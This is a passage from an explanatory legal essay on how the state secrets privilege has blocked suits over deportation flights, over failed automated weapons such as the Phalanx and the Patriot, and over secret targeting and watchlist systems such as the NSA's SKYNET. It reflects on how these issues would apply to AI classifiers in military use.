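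The Justice Department updated the policy in 2022 and told the Supreme Court in 2025 that it had reviewed *Fazaga* again under the new version, so the policy appears to have survived the change of administration. But it is an internal rule that a plaintiff cannot ask a judge to enforce.

Without regular reports, nobody outside the government can say how often it claims the privilege. The political scientists William Weaver and Robert Pallitto found four cases from 1953 to 1976 and 51 from 1977 to 2001 in reported court decisions. Their count misses claims that left no published opinion, and people who never sued because they expected to lose. The increase may partly reflect more national security lawsuits. In December 2025 the Justice Department's *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* in *Fazaga* called state-secrets cases "generally uncommon", without giving a number.

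### The deportation claims of 2025

The second Trump administration claimed the privilege over deportations in cases where judges were asking whether officials had obeyed court orders. On March 15, 2025, the government flew Venezuelans it accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua to a prison in El Salvador. Judge James Boasberg had ordered it not to remove them under the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime law. When he asked for details of the flights, three cabinet members signed declarations supporting a privilege claim, according to OPB (2025).

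The Justice Department's *Notice Invoking State Secrets Privilege* (2025) argued that confirming the flight times would help enemies track future flights, and that disclosure would make foreign governments less willing to cooperate. It cited the mosaic theory and *Zubaydah*. The department also refused to let Boasberg see the details privately, saying he had no need for them. ACLU of DC (2025), a filing for the plaintiffs, answered that the government had already conceded enough to prove disobedience, namely that the planes had landed abroad and let the passengers off after the judge's order.

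At a hearing in April, Boasberg pressed the government to name another case in which the privilege had covered unclassified information, according to WBHM's *Judge considers 'contempt' after Trump officials stonewall ruling on migrant removal flights*. In the *JGG Contempt Opinion* (2025), issued later that month, he found probable cause to hold the government in criminal contempt. KEYT reports that he cast doubt on the privilege claim but decided he did not need the withheld details. In December he was still seeking testimony because Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem's declaration did not show whether the violation had been willful, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Summons DOJ Lawyers for Testimony in Contempt Probe* (2025).

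The other case concerned Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom the government deported to El Salvador despite an order protecting him from removal there. Judge Paula Xinis allowed his lawyers to investigate what officials were doing to bring him back. Rubio and others claimed the privilege over much of the information the lawyers sought. At a hearing on May 16, 2025, Xinis called the government's explanation inadequate and compared it to "take my word for it", as PBS News (2025) reports.

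A lawyer for the government then said it was withholding no document solely as a state secret, according to The Hill's *Judge says DOJ’s explanation for state secrets privilege in Abrego Garcia case*. Most of the withheld material was supposedly protected as internal deliberation. Of the 164 documents Abrego Garcia's lawyers had received, 132 were copies of court filings and their own requests. The government brought him back in June to face criminal charges, and Xinis does not seem to have issued a written ruling on the privilege.

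Just Security argued that neither claim could succeed because the government itself had made the critical facts public. That argument is stronger here than it was for Abu Zubaydah, who relied on foreign courts and the press. An official's statement is the kind of confirmation the Supreme Court thought was missing in his case. Still, both judges mostly worked around the privilege, and neither case produced a definitive ruling that it cannot cover unclassified facts or facts that officials have already disclosed.

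### Can Congress change the rules?

How far Congress could change the privilege, for example by requiring judges to read the disputed evidence, depends on whether the privilege comes from common law or the Constitution. In principle, Congress can replace a judge-made rule with a statute that addresses the point directly. It has much less room to change a power that the Constitution gives the president.

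*Reynolds* treated the privilege as an established rule of evidence and did not settle its constitutional basis. Courts usually call it common law. Trenga, in the no-fly case, described it as a judge-made rule, not a form of immunity. But in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court connected military and diplomatic secrets with the president's constitutional duties, and the Fourth Circuit said in 2007 that the privilege "performs a function of constitutional significance". In its *Fazaga* petition, the Justice Department argued that the privilege is based on both common law and the Constitution.

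The Nation's *The “State Secrets” Privilege Is a Tool of Injustice* argues instead that nothing in the Constitution's text supports such a privilege. But the text makes the president commander in chief, and that job seems to require some power to keep military secrets. The harder question is whether this power includes deciding what a court may see. Gorsuch argued in *Zubaydah* that judges must weigh the president's powers against those the Constitution gives Congress and the courts.

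The Supreme Court did not decide in *Fazaga* whether Congress can displace the privilege, because it found that Congress had not tried to. A clearer statute would force the Court to decide. Even if the privilege is partly constitutional, Congress might still be able to regulate how judges review a claim, as it already does for surveillance applications and classified evidence in criminal trials.

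### How much judges should defer

The main argument for deference is that judges are bad at predicting what an enemy could learn from a document. They see one case at a time and know little about what foreign intelligence services have already collected. Showing judges the evidence also carries some risk of a leak. In *Sterling*, the Fourth Circuit said that courts need not "play with fire" by risking an accidental disclosure.

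Opponents respond that judges already read classified evidence in surveillance, FOIA and criminal cases. The Justice Department argues in its *Fazaga* reply that these cases are different. In a FOIA case, the judge only has to decide whether officials classified a record properly. In a criminal case, prosecutors can drop the charges if the trial becomes too dangerous, but the government cannot drop a lawsuit filed against it. This difference is a good reason not to force the government to reveal secrets to a plaintiff, but a much weaker reason to keep the judge from reading them.

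Ashley Deeks told OPB that critics also worry officials use the privilege to hide illegal or embarrassing conduct. Judges who defer completely will not catch this. The accident report in *Reynolds* shows that a document may contain much less than an official suggests, and the Pentagon has admitted that it often over-classifies information, which gives judges another reason to check officials' claims.

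Judges have more reason to defer to the government on some parts of a claim than on others. A judge is poorly placed to predict whether publishing Maven's alert threshold would help an armed group avoid detection. But the judge can find out whether a general has already announced the threshold, whether the plaintiff needs the exact number, and whether a redacted test report would be enough.

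## Suits over weapons that misidentified or missed a target

No court seems to have ruled on whether a military AI system was defective. The closest precedents are four lawsuits over older automated weapons: two over a ship's gun that did not stop incoming missiles, one over a guided missile that hit American Marines, and one over an air-defense system that shot down an American pilot. These weapons relied on radar, other sensors and rules written by engineers, not on models trained on examples. But the plaintiffs had to prove much the same things as someone suing over a faulty AI system: what the system was supposed to do, what it did, and that the manufacturer was to blame. The *Feres* rule kept the plaintiffs, most of them relatives of dead service members, from suing the government. They sued the manufacturers instead, and all of them lost before trial.

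### The missiles that hit the USS Stark

On May 17, 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the USS Stark, an American frigate in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 of the crew. The Stark carried the Phalanx, a gun with its own radar that can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile automatically. The Navy's investigation blamed the crew, finding that the captain had not recognized the threat from the plane or used radar to warn off the pilot, that sailors had not stood watch properly, and that the weapons were not ready. Iraq paid about $27 million, which the United States passed on to the families.

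David Zuckerbraun, who administered the estate of Earl Ryals, one of the dead sailors, sued General Dynamics and five other contractors in 1990. He alleged that they had negligently designed, built and tested the ship's weapons, and that General Dynamics had hidden the results of reliability tests. The Navy secretary, H. Lawrence Garrett, claimed the state secrets privilege.

Garrett's public declaration shows how much the privilege can cover. The Navy had classified the Phalanx's reaction time, its probability of a kill, test results on the gun's effectiveness, and reports of uncorrected defects. It had also classified the false alarm rate of the ship's radar and how accurately the ship's detection equipment identified enemy radar signals. Garrett also claimed the privilege over the rules of engagement, which told the captain when he could shoot.

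In *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1991), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, upheld the dismissal of the suit. It said that the companies' liability depended on three questions:

1. What were the Phalanx and the ship's other weapons supposed to do?
2. If they were supposed to stop this attack, did the crew try to use them?
3. If so, did they fail because of the companies' negligence?

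The court held that nobody could answer these questions, or even argue about them, without classified data. Zuckerbraun had offered no evidence of his own. He asked for discovery, in which each side can demand evidence from the other before trial, but the judges thought any unclassified evidence he could get would be no more reliable than "dockside rumor".

The judges also refused to send the case back for a private review of the records. They reasoned that any record on the subjects in Garrett's list was privileged and any other record was irrelevant. This reasoning goes too far because it treats every document about the Phalanx as equally dangerous. An email telling a technician to change a failed test result could help prove fraud without helping anyone build a better missile.

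In a suit over Barisha, Barakat's lawyers would first need to know whether Maven was supposed to find vehicles or hostile vehicles, and only the specification would show that.

### Why 2,500 pages were not enough

Other Stark plaintiffs, including relatives of 23 of the dead sailors, sued in Texas and were much better prepared. They filed 2,500 pages of material that they said was already public, including eleven congressional reports, press articles and eight sworn declarations, one from the Stark's former captain, Glenn Brindel, and two from former General Dynamics employees. The Navy would not say whether any of the material was classified.

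The plaintiffs still lost in *Bareford v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1992). The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, accepted that a judge or jury might conclude from this material that there were "problems, or even wrongdoing" in how General Dynamics had made and tested the Phalanx. But the evidence described the gun's general performance limits, while the plaintiffs had to show that the Navy intended the Phalanx to destroy this missile in these circumstances, and why it did not. A published report that a detector misses one truck in ten would have the same weakness, since it would not show that the detector should have found a particular truck on an unlit road.

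The court gave a second reason, which would have ended the case even if the evidence had been sufficient. Brindel and the former employees knew classified facts as well as public ones, and a witness under cross-examination could reveal a secret by accident. Even an objection can reveal one, as the judges explained with an example from *Fitzgerald v. Penthouse* (1985), a libel case about Navy research on dolphins. If an official testifies that one fact is not secret, and the government then objects to a question about another, listeners can guess that the other fact is secret.

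The plaintiffs also had little chance to contest what the government told the trial judge. One day before the hearing on dismissal, government lawyers privately showed him an admiral's affidavit and the full Navy investigation. They told the plaintiffs about it the same day, and nobody made a transcript. The Fifth Circuit said the plaintiffs should have had notice in time to object, but it called the mistake harmless because its own decision did not rely on the private material.

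The worry about witnesses is reasonable for a gun that protected much of the fleet. The court's first reason is harder on plaintiffs than it looks, because a weapon's intended performance in a particular attack appears mainly in its specifications and test plans. If those are secret, more public evidence will not help much, and a family could prove that a company had tested a weapon badly and still lose.

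### A missile that hit Marines

On January 29, 1991, during the Gulf War, an American A-10 attack plane fired a Maverick missile that struck a light armored vehicle near the Kuwaiti-Saudi border, killing six Marines. Their families sued the manufacturer, Hughes Aircraft. Because *Boyle* protects contractors mainly against claims about a design that the government approved, the families alleged a manufacturing defect, meaning that the company had built this missile badly.

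Judge Letts of the federal trial court in Los Angeles dismissed the suit in *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co.* (1993) on three separate grounds. He first held that federal law displaced the families' claims. In his view, nobody could sue over the manufacture of advanced weapons with no civilian counterpart, even if the government did not claim the privilege. He also held that suits over combat deaths were barred, however simple the weapon. He thought fear of liability might slow wartime production, and that the government could end bad suppliers' contracts or prosecute them.

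*Hencely* has weakened this ground considerably, because a company that builds a missile badly has not followed the military's instructions. Letts also trusted the government to do its own policing, which assumes that officials will want to expose a supplier whose product they approved.

His second ground was the privilege, which the Air Force secretary and the acting defense secretary had claimed. The families had no direct evidence of a defect and hoped to prove one by eliminating the other explanations, which would have required examining the pilot's orders and tactics. Hughes might have blamed the pilot, or argued that the Marines had entered a restricted area or that the missile was badly designed rather than badly made. All of these arguments involved secret information.

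The families then narrowed their request and asked that, before the judge dismissed the case, Hughes declare that the missile had gone astray because of Iraqi countermeasures, electromagnetic interference or a failure of its protection against countermeasures. Letts refused, because even a yes or no would reveal something about what could throw the missile off course. His concern was reasonable, since a yes could have helped Iraq or another enemy. The same objection would apply to asking whether a detector mistook a farm truck for a launcher because of snow.

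Letts's third ground was that the case raised a political question. The Ninth Circuit had said in *Koohi* that courts could hear a suit over the Iranian airliner, but Letts distinguished that case by arguing that the military's relationship with its own soldiers belongs to the executive branch. A Massachusetts judge, however, rejected a political question defense in the Patriot case described below.

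Letts noted that some courts do not let contractors use the *Boyle* defense for manufacturing defects. That limit could matter more for AI than it did for missiles, because the line between a design defect and a manufacturing defect would be unclear for a trained model. Suppose the Pentagon approves a plan for training a detector, and the company's labelers then mark 2,000 tractors as missile launchers by mistake. That looks like a manufacturing defect, because the company did not follow the plan. If the Pentagon approved a training set with no tractors, the failure looks more like a design defect. The plaintiff could not tell which it was without the training data and the plan, and Letts would have regarded both as too sensitive to disclose.

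### The Patriot that shot down a Navy pilot

On April 2, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Patriot can identify approaching objects by interpreting identification signals from friendly aircraft, or by using software that judges from radar whether an object is an airplane, a ballistic missile or another kind of missile. White's widow, Akiko Ohata White, sued the manufacturer, Raytheon. She alleged that the system had misidentified her husband's plane as an enemy missile, and that Raytheon knew from earlier cases that it made such mistakes with alarming frequency.

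The Patriot suit is the closest precedent for a suit over a military AI system, because it was about software that sorts objects into types. It also got further than the other three suits. In December 2007 Judge Richard Stearns rejected Raytheon's argument that the Army's decision to use the Patriot was a political question, and the two sides began exchanging evidence. The widow's lawyers asked to question three current or former Army officers. Raytheon asked the Army for its investigation reports and the rules of engagement. In June 2008 Stearns paused the exchange so that the government could decide whether to intervene.

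That September the Army secretary, Peter Geren, claimed the privilege over technical information about the Patriot's design, performance and vulnerabilities, especially its identification and classification software. He also claimed it over the battery's rules of engagement and orders.

Raytheon then asked Stearns to dismiss the case because it could not defend itself without that information. It said the Army had used the Patriot for 35 years, knew the limits of its target identification, set limits it considered acceptable and sent the system to war anyway. It also said the Army had concluded that the crew could have prevented the accident by following procedure. To use the *Boyle* defense, Raytheon would have had to show the specifications, the tests of the system against them and what the Army knew, all of which were privileged.

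In *White v. Raytheon Company* (2008), Judge Stearns accepted that the widow could make a prima facie case from public information. But after reading a classified declaration by Geren, he dismissed the suit because he saw "no practical means" of letting Raytheon "mount a fair defense" without revealing state secrets.

The widow in *White* had enough public evidence. She lost because the company could not present its defense in court, so better evidence could not have helped her. A plaintiff who finds a leaked test report or persuades a former engineer to testify could have the same problem.

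The ruling is open to two criticisms. Stearns relied on a D.C. Circuit decision that allows dismissal after a judge has privately reviewed the privileged record and found that the defendant has a valid defense. His opinion mentions a review of Geren's declaration but not of the specifications or test results. He also found that Raytheon needed secrets to make its argument but did not say that the argument was true. In *Fazaga*, the Ninth Circuit later required judges to check whether the defense is valid, and the Supreme Court has left the question open.

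The other criticism is that Raytheon had already presented part of its defense without secrets. The company listed seven apparent errors by the military or the pilot, several of them taken from an August 2003 letter in the court file by the commander of American naval forces in the region. According to that letter, the crew had apparently not called up more data on the target before firing, and had not ordered the missile to destroy itself in flight. The pilot may not have switched on his identification signal. A radar plane was correctly tracking him as friendly, but the Army had not connected the Patriot to the rest of the air-defense network.

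A jury could have considered all of this, but making Raytheon rely on that letter alone would have been unfair. The company could not have explained what the crew's orders required, or shown that the Army knew how often the software made mistakes. Someone had to bear the burden of the secrecy, and Stearns put it on the widow, although she had done nothing to create the secret.

A similar problem ended the 2026 software suit that Law360 reported, almost certainly *Geospatial Technology Associates, LLC v. United States*. According to Morgan Lewis' *From Critical Materials to Bid Protests, Contractors Face New Supply Chain* (2026), the Court of Federal Claims spent several years trying to keep the case going without the privileged evidence, then concluded that the government could not defend itself properly without it and that a trial would risk disclosure.

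### The number that decides the case

An invented example helps show what was missing in *White*. Suppose an AI classifier screens 100,000 objects in the sky during a war, 100 of them hostile. It catches 95 percent of the hostile objects and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 99,900, producing 95 true alerts and 999 false ones. More than 90 percent of its alerts are therefore wrong, and one of the false alerts leads a crew to shoot down a friendly plane.

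Whether the company broke its promise depends on the false-alert rate that the contract allowed. A system with ten false alerts for every true one could have met that standard, even though the pilot's family may think it must be defective.

| What the contract allowed | False alerts allowed | Actual false alerts | Did the system meet the contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 999 | 999 | Yes |
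| 0.1 percent | About 100 | 999 | No, it was about ten times worse than promised |
| 0.1 percent normally, 5 percent when an enemy is jamming the radar | About 1,080, if 20,000 of the harmless objects passed during jamming | 999 | Perhaps |

If the contract allowed a 1 percent error rate, the company met its specification, which is one of the three things it must show under *Boyle*. The family could still argue that a system this inaccurate was unreasonably dangerous under state law. But the company would reply that the government had chosen the error rate, and it would probably win if it had also warned the government of the dangers it knew about. If the contract allowed only 0.1 percent, the company would lose that defense.

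The last row of the table resembles *Bareford*, where general evidence about the Phalanx did not show what the Navy expected of it in that attack. The total of 999 false alerts is within the allowance, but the contract allowed only about 80 in normal conditions. If 500 of the 999 came on days without jamming, the system was far worse than promised on those days. The family would need to know the allowance for each condition, the number of false alerts in each, and the conditions on the day the pilot died.

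Geren's claim covered this kind of fact. Raytheon said in its brief that it needed privileged information to show that the Army had set "acceptable failure rates" for identifying targets. The claim also specifically covered information on what degraded the Patriot's performance, whether natural or man-made. The Army blamed part of the accident on an "electromagnetic anomaly", and the widow would have had to challenge that conclusion without the data behind it.

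The government has a good reason to keep some of these numbers secret. An enemy who learned that the Pentagon tolerates fifty times as many false alerts during jamming would know that jamming confuses the classifier, and might jam the radar to make crews distrust their alerts or fire at their own planes. But a court can decide whether the system met the permitted rate without publishing that rate. The family's claim depends on how the actual rate compares with the permitted one, and that comparison reveals less than either number does.

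The rate also reflects a choice that a court would find hard to second-guess. A stricter setting might cut the false alerts from 999 to 100 but catch only 80 of the hostile objects, letting 15 more missiles through. If the Army preferred more alerts because its soldiers were under missile attack, it made the sort of decision that *Boyle* protects, but *Boyle* should not protect the company if it chose the setting without telling the Army. A court could learn who chose the setting only from the records.

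### When the company also sells the model to the public

Nobody outside the military could buy a Patriot and test it, but some of the AI the government now uses, such as Claude, also comes in a commercial version.

An expert working for a plaintiff could test a commercial detector fairly cheaply. She could run 10,000 drone images of harmless vehicles through the product and count the false alerts. If the false-alert rate is 1 percent, she should find about 100, and chance would rarely take the count below 80 or above 120. If the rate is 0.1 percent, she should find about 10. She could easily tell the two rates apart without any classified documents. She could repeat the test with snow, darkness or farm trucks, and check whether a competing product does better. The company's public documentation might also state an accuracy rate, which would give the court a standard that is not secret.

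This evidence could supply the prima facie case that the court found missing in *Zuckerbraun*. It would also weaken the argument that the whole subject is secret. Letts limited his broadest rule in *Bentzlin* to weapons without a civilian counterpart. By contrast, he thought a suit over an Army truck whose standard design had not changed since World War II could go ahead, with the privilege covering only the truck's special military features. A commercial model on a classified network is in some ways like that truck.

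A commercial sale could also help plaintiffs avoid the problem that ended *White*, where Raytheon said it needed secrets for its *Boyle* defense. *Boyle* generally does not cover stock products, so a company that sells the government its ordinary model should not be able to end a suit by arguing that secrecy keeps it from raising that defense.

The government would probably reply that the version it used was not the one the expert tested. Its model may have had different training, run on military sensors and used a threshold set by officials. That could be true, but the extra training might have made the model either better or worse at recognizing trucks. The plaintiff could not answer this argument without information about the military version, and the government would claim the privilege over that information.

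The government would also argue that any official response to the expert's results would do harm. In *Bareford* it said that official acknowledgment makes data more credible to an enemy, even when the data is already public. The Fifth Circuit thought that this argument had a "troubling sweep" and did not rely on it, but the Supreme Court has since accepted a similar argument in *Zubaydah*. The government could therefore object if a company engineer testified that the commercial detector and the one used in a strike share the same weakness.

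This second reply is strong against questions about which model the military used on a particular night, but much weaker against questions about how the commercial product performs, because the company sells that product openly and any foreign government can test it. A plaintiff would benefit from questioning the company only about the public version for as long as possible, and from using officials' public statements to prove the link to the military version.

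Even then, the government could point to what happened after the alert. In *White*, Raytheon blamed a crew that had not checked its target, and the crew's orders were secret. It may be well documented that a commercial detector mistakes farm trucks for launchers, but the company could still say that the operators knew this and were supposed to check. Testing the public product would not show what the operators' orders were.

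## Suits by people whom a secret system may have singled out

People whom a secret program has picked out for surveillance, a travel ban or a missile strike usually can't prove it, whereas the families in the Stark, Maverick and Patriot cases knew which weapon had failed. In March 2017 two journalists sued the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies because they believed they were on the "Kill List", their name for the people the United States has approved for killing. Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, a Syrian and Pakistani citizen, had worked for Al Jazeera for more than 20 years and had interviewed Osama bin Laden. Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American, reported from rebel-held parts of Syria. Zaidan's evidence came from SKYNET, the NSA's program for finding Al Qaeda couriers.

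### How SKYNET scored people

The NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a slide presentation that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked, explains the method. The analysts had the phones of seven known couriers and searched about 55 million phone identities seen in Pakistan for other people who used their phones in similar ways. For each identity, the software computed 80 measures of travel and calling, such as the average number of incoming calls a day. A second presentation, which The Intercept (2015) described, listed other signs, including frequent changes of SIM card, overnight trips and phones that only received calls.

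The analysts then trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many simple decision trees. They gave it the phones of six couriers and a sample of other Pakistani phones, which they assumed did not belong to couriers, and checked whether it could find the seventh courier's phone. They repeated this for each courier. At a setting that caught half of the couriers, the model wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of the other phones. When the analysts added phones from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", the rate fell to 0.008 percent.

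Even the lower rate would produce about 4,400 false flags among 55 million phones, and the higher one about 99,000. If Pakistan had 100 couriers, a hypothetical number, the improved model would catch 50 of them, and about 99 of every 100 flagged phones would belong to people who were not couriers. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist* reports that the data scientist Patrick Ball criticized the size of the test. With only seven couriers, finding or missing one changes the success rate by 14 percentage points.

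The analysts were encouraged that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already NSA surveillance targets, when a random choice would have found fewer than one. This is evidence that the program found the sort of people the NSA already suspected. Zaidan's score suggests that it is much weaker evidence that they were couriers. His phone probably scored highest among those that had traveled to both Peshawar and Lahore. The slide labels him a member of Al Qaeda and also notes that he works for Al Jazeera. He denies belonging to Al Qaeda, and a reporter who visits militants for interviews could easily travel and make calls like a courier. The Intercept noticed that the slide also included a watchlist number for him, so the government had probably suspected him before SKYNET scored him.

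Nobody has shown that a SKYNET score led to a strike. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* repeats a claim from the news site Ars Technica, and SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people* disputes that claim. The slides describe the results as preliminary and mention no strikes. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it more likely that officials used such scores as one source among several. That seems right, but outsiders still don't know how much weight officials gave a score.

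### Why only Kareem's claim survived at first

Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal trial court in Washington ruled on the government's first motion to dismiss in June 2018, in *Zaidan v. Trump*. Over the government's objection, she let Zaidan rely on leaked classified slides, because he had never worked for the government and so had no duty to keep its secrets. But the slides showed only that SKYNET had flagged him. To infer that he was on the Kill List, she would have had to assume that everyone SKYNET flagged was on it. Zaidan had not named any flagged person whom the United States had tried to kill, which would have been hard to do because most of the names are secret. She dismissed his claims for lack of standing, and he did not appeal.

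Kareem had no document, but he had survived five explosions in three months of 2016. Two strikes hit his employer's office in Idlib while he was inside. A third hit the place where he had been setting up an interview, just after he walked up a nearby hill. A fourth destroyed a colleague's vehicle and flipped the truck he was sitting in. The fifth exploded a few yards from his car. Collyer thought Syria might have been behind the attacks, but she let him continue because a plaintiff at that stage needs only a plausible explanation, not the most plausible one.

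Collyer refused to decide whether listing Kareem was sensible or authorized, since both were political questions. She let his constitutional claims proceed, including his claim that his own government owed him a hearing before it could kill him. Under a 2013 presidential policy, officials in Washington reviewed proposed targets, and the president decided if the target was American, so Collyer did not treat the alleged listing as a battlefield decision.

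### The privilege claim

The two sides spent two months trying to settle. The government offered to read whatever Kareem wanted to submit and consider whether it had decided to target him or was thinking of doing so. He declined because he wanted to see the government's information so he could respond to it. He then asked for evidence on whether and why the United States had targeted him, how it chose targets, and whether it had carried out the five strikes.

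In January 2019 the government claimed the state secrets privilege. Patrick Shanahan, the acting defense secretary, and Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, each filed a public declaration and a classified one. In the public declarations, they argued that a person who learned he was a target could change his habits and escape. They said that confirming the government had information on someone could also reveal how it was collected, and that disclosing details about strikes could hinder operations in Syria.

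Kareem gave four reasons for rejecting the claim, and Collyer answered each in *Zaidan et al v. Trump et al* (2019):

- He argued that the right to a hearing before the government kills a citizen outweighs the privilege. She replied that a valid claim is absolute, though his need for the evidence required her to examine it closely.
- He proposed limiting the evidence to the judge and lawyers with clearances, as in criminal trials. She replied that the rules for criminal trials do not carry over to a civil suit against the government.
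- He pointed out that officials had already admitted killing an American, Anwar al-Aulaqi, in Yemen in 2011. She held that disclosing one target does not oblige the government to disclose others.
- He wanted to prevent an injury, whereas earlier plaintiffs had complained of past ones. She accepted the difference but found no precedent that made it matter.

Collyer dismissed the suit in September 2019. She reasoned that without the evidence, Kareem could not show that the United States had targeted him and the government could not defend itself, and that any trial risked exposing secrets.

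### The D.C. Circuit's answer

Kareem appealed, and in January 2021 the D.C. Circuit held in *Kareem v. Haspel* that he lacked standing. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented in Anthropic's case, wrote the opinion. The court vacated the ruling on the privilege without deciding whether it was correct.

To establish standing, Kareem had to plausibly allege that the United States had launched at least one of the strikes and had aimed it at him. Henderson noted that Syria, Russia and several other forces were fighting in the area. Kareem had attributed one strike to a Hellfire, a missile carried by American drones, but his lawyer conceded that this was uncertain. In his brief, Kareem argued that nobody can identify a missile's owner "while it is being fired at him." The supposed Hellfire had hit a colleague's vehicle, not Kareem's. Syria had a clear motive to attack a news organization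 that gave rebels a voice, and the State Department had cited findings that Syria routinely targeted journalists.

Henderson worried that a looser standard would let anyone with a phone, some contact with militants and several explosions nearby sue. Her doubts about the individual strikes are fair, and a reporter at the front of a civil war will have near misses even if nobody is hunting him. But she gave the five strikes together little weight, and she came close to requiring Kareem to show that his explanation was the most likely. Collyer's approach would let more weak cases survive a motion to dismiss, but it would also give plaintiffs some chance of obtaining the facts they lack.

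Kareem had to show that the United States had selected him before he could ask for evidence of the selection, and the selection was secret. The trial court ruled against him because of the privilege. On the appeals court's reasoning, he would have lost even without it, because his complaint failed before he could demand any evidence.

Even direct proof may not be enough to establish standing. In *Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Bush* (2007), the government had accidentally given an Islamic charity's lawyers a classified document, which the lawyers believed showed surveillance of the charity. The Ninth Circuit held that the privilege covered the document and that the charity could not use its lawyers' memories of it to prove standing. By contrast, Zaidan could cite his leaked slides, over which the government had not formally claimed the privilege.

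### Plaintiffs who had something to show

Some plaintiffs have been able to show that a secret system affected them, even without access to secret evidence, because they were refused boarding at an airport. The government can decline to explain a no-fly listing, but the passenger knows that he was not allowed on the plane.

Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, had evidence that she had been on the no-fly list. In January 2005, police handcuffed her at the San Francisco airport, where she had asked for a wheelchair after surgery, and held her for about two hours. A Homeland Security official then told her that her name had been removed from the list. She could also prove that the State Department revoked her student visa weeks later.

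In *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014), Judge William Alsup read the disputed documents himself and upheld the privilege for nearly all of the classified ones. The government had told him that neither side could use the withheld evidence, but as the trial approached, it argued that the case had to end because the core of the case was secret. Alsup refused to dismiss the case and tried it on unclassified evidence.

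That evidence was enough to find the mistake. An FBI agent, Kevin Kelley, had filled in the nomination form backwards, ticking the lists he wanted Ibrahim on instead of the ones to leave her off. This put her on the no-fly list, which he had not intended. He learned of his error eight years later, when her lawyers questioned him under oath. The government conceded that she posed no threat. Alsup ordered it to correct every database that might have copied the error and to tell her that she was off the no-fly list.

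Ibrahim did not win on every issue. The government had put her back in its main terrorist database in 2009 under a secret exception to its usual standard, and Alsup found that classified information, if accurate, justified refusing her a visa. The privilege blocked that part of her case. The two sides kept disputing whether the government had acted in bad faith until the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Homeland Security v. Ibrahim* (2019).

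Gulet Mohamed, a 19-year-old American, could show that an airline had refused to fly him home to Virginia from Kuwait in 2011. He sued, and was soon allowed to fly. AP reports that government lawyers later argued that the court could not decide the case without exposing secrets about him and how officials choose names for the no-fly list. Judge Anthony Trenga, who had read the documents privately, rejected that argument in 2014 and again in 2015. He also ruled that the government's procedure for challenging a listing was inadequate, as he later summarized in *Elhady v. Kable*. But in 2017, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mohamed v. Holder*, he ruled for the government on Mohamed's broader argument that the list itself violated his rights.

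The plaintiffs in *Elhady* were 23 Americans who inferred from their treatment while traveling that they were on the wider terrorist watchlist. Judge Trenga ruled for them in 2019. The Fourth Circuit reversed his ruling in 2021 on legal grounds rather than for lack of proof, mainly because it did not think that delays and searches at airports and borders took away a liberty that the Constitution protects.

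Yonas Fikre, an American from Portland, Oregon, had the simplest evidence that he had been singled out. By his account, two FBI agents told him at the American embassy in Sudan that he was on the no-fly list and offered to help him get off it if he informed on people at his mosque. He refused and later sued. The government then removed him from the list and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The ACLU's *Federal Bureau of Investigation et al v Yonas Fikre* (2023), a brief supporting him, argued that the government regularly used short statements about a person's status to end such suits.

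In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Fikre, but only to let him continue his suit. An official had sworn that the government would not put him back on the No Fly List based on the information it then had. The Court found this insufficient to end the case because it did not rule out relisting him if he did the same things again. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, added that the government need not disclose classified information to show that such a case is over.

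### Wikimedia's argument from volume

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, tried to prove surveillance without a refused boarding or an agent's disclosure. In 2015 it sued over Upstream, a program in which the NSA searches international internet traffic as it crosses the main cables and switches. Wikimedia argued that its communications were so numerous and widespread that they crossed every internet link into the country. Public records, including a declassified surveillance court opinion, indicated that the NSA monitored at least one of those links. An expert testified that, for technical reasons, the NSA would have to copy everything on a link to search it. If all three points were right, the NSA must have copied some of Wikimedia's traffic.

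The government's expert replied that the NSA could in theory have set its equipment to skip Wikimedia's traffic. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit held that Wikimedia's evidence was strong enough to justify a trial on standing, then ended the suit under the privilege because a trial would have to examine what the NSA copied. Judge Diana Gribbon Motz objected that the government had won with far-fetched hypothetical defenses. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in 2023.

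Wikimedia got further than Kareem in proving that a secret program had affected it, but still lost. Ibrahim did better because her complaint concerned an error that the government had admitted, so Alsup could correct it without learning or revealing anything about how the list worked.

### What changes when software does the selecting

Ibrahim's lawyers found the mistake because a person had made it and they could question him. If a random forest had flagged her, they could have questioned the engineers about the training data, but nobody would have decided that she in particular looked suspicious. The usual standard for the main terrorist database requires facts that an official can articulate. A high score does not meet it unless someone can say which behavior produced the score and why that behavior suggests terrorism. But the executive branch wrote the standard, and Judge Alsup held that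 it may make secret exceptions, which could include one for scores.

Errors would also be harder to remove from a trained model than from a watchlist. Alsup compared bad watchlist data to "a bad credit report that will never go away", and ordered officials to trace it through each database. SKYNET's analysts had trained their model partly on phones that turned up in reports about couriers. If one of those reports was wrong, the model learned from an innocent person's habits and may have raised the scores of others who lived the same way. Fixing the error would mean correcting the report, retraining the model and checking everyone it had flagged.

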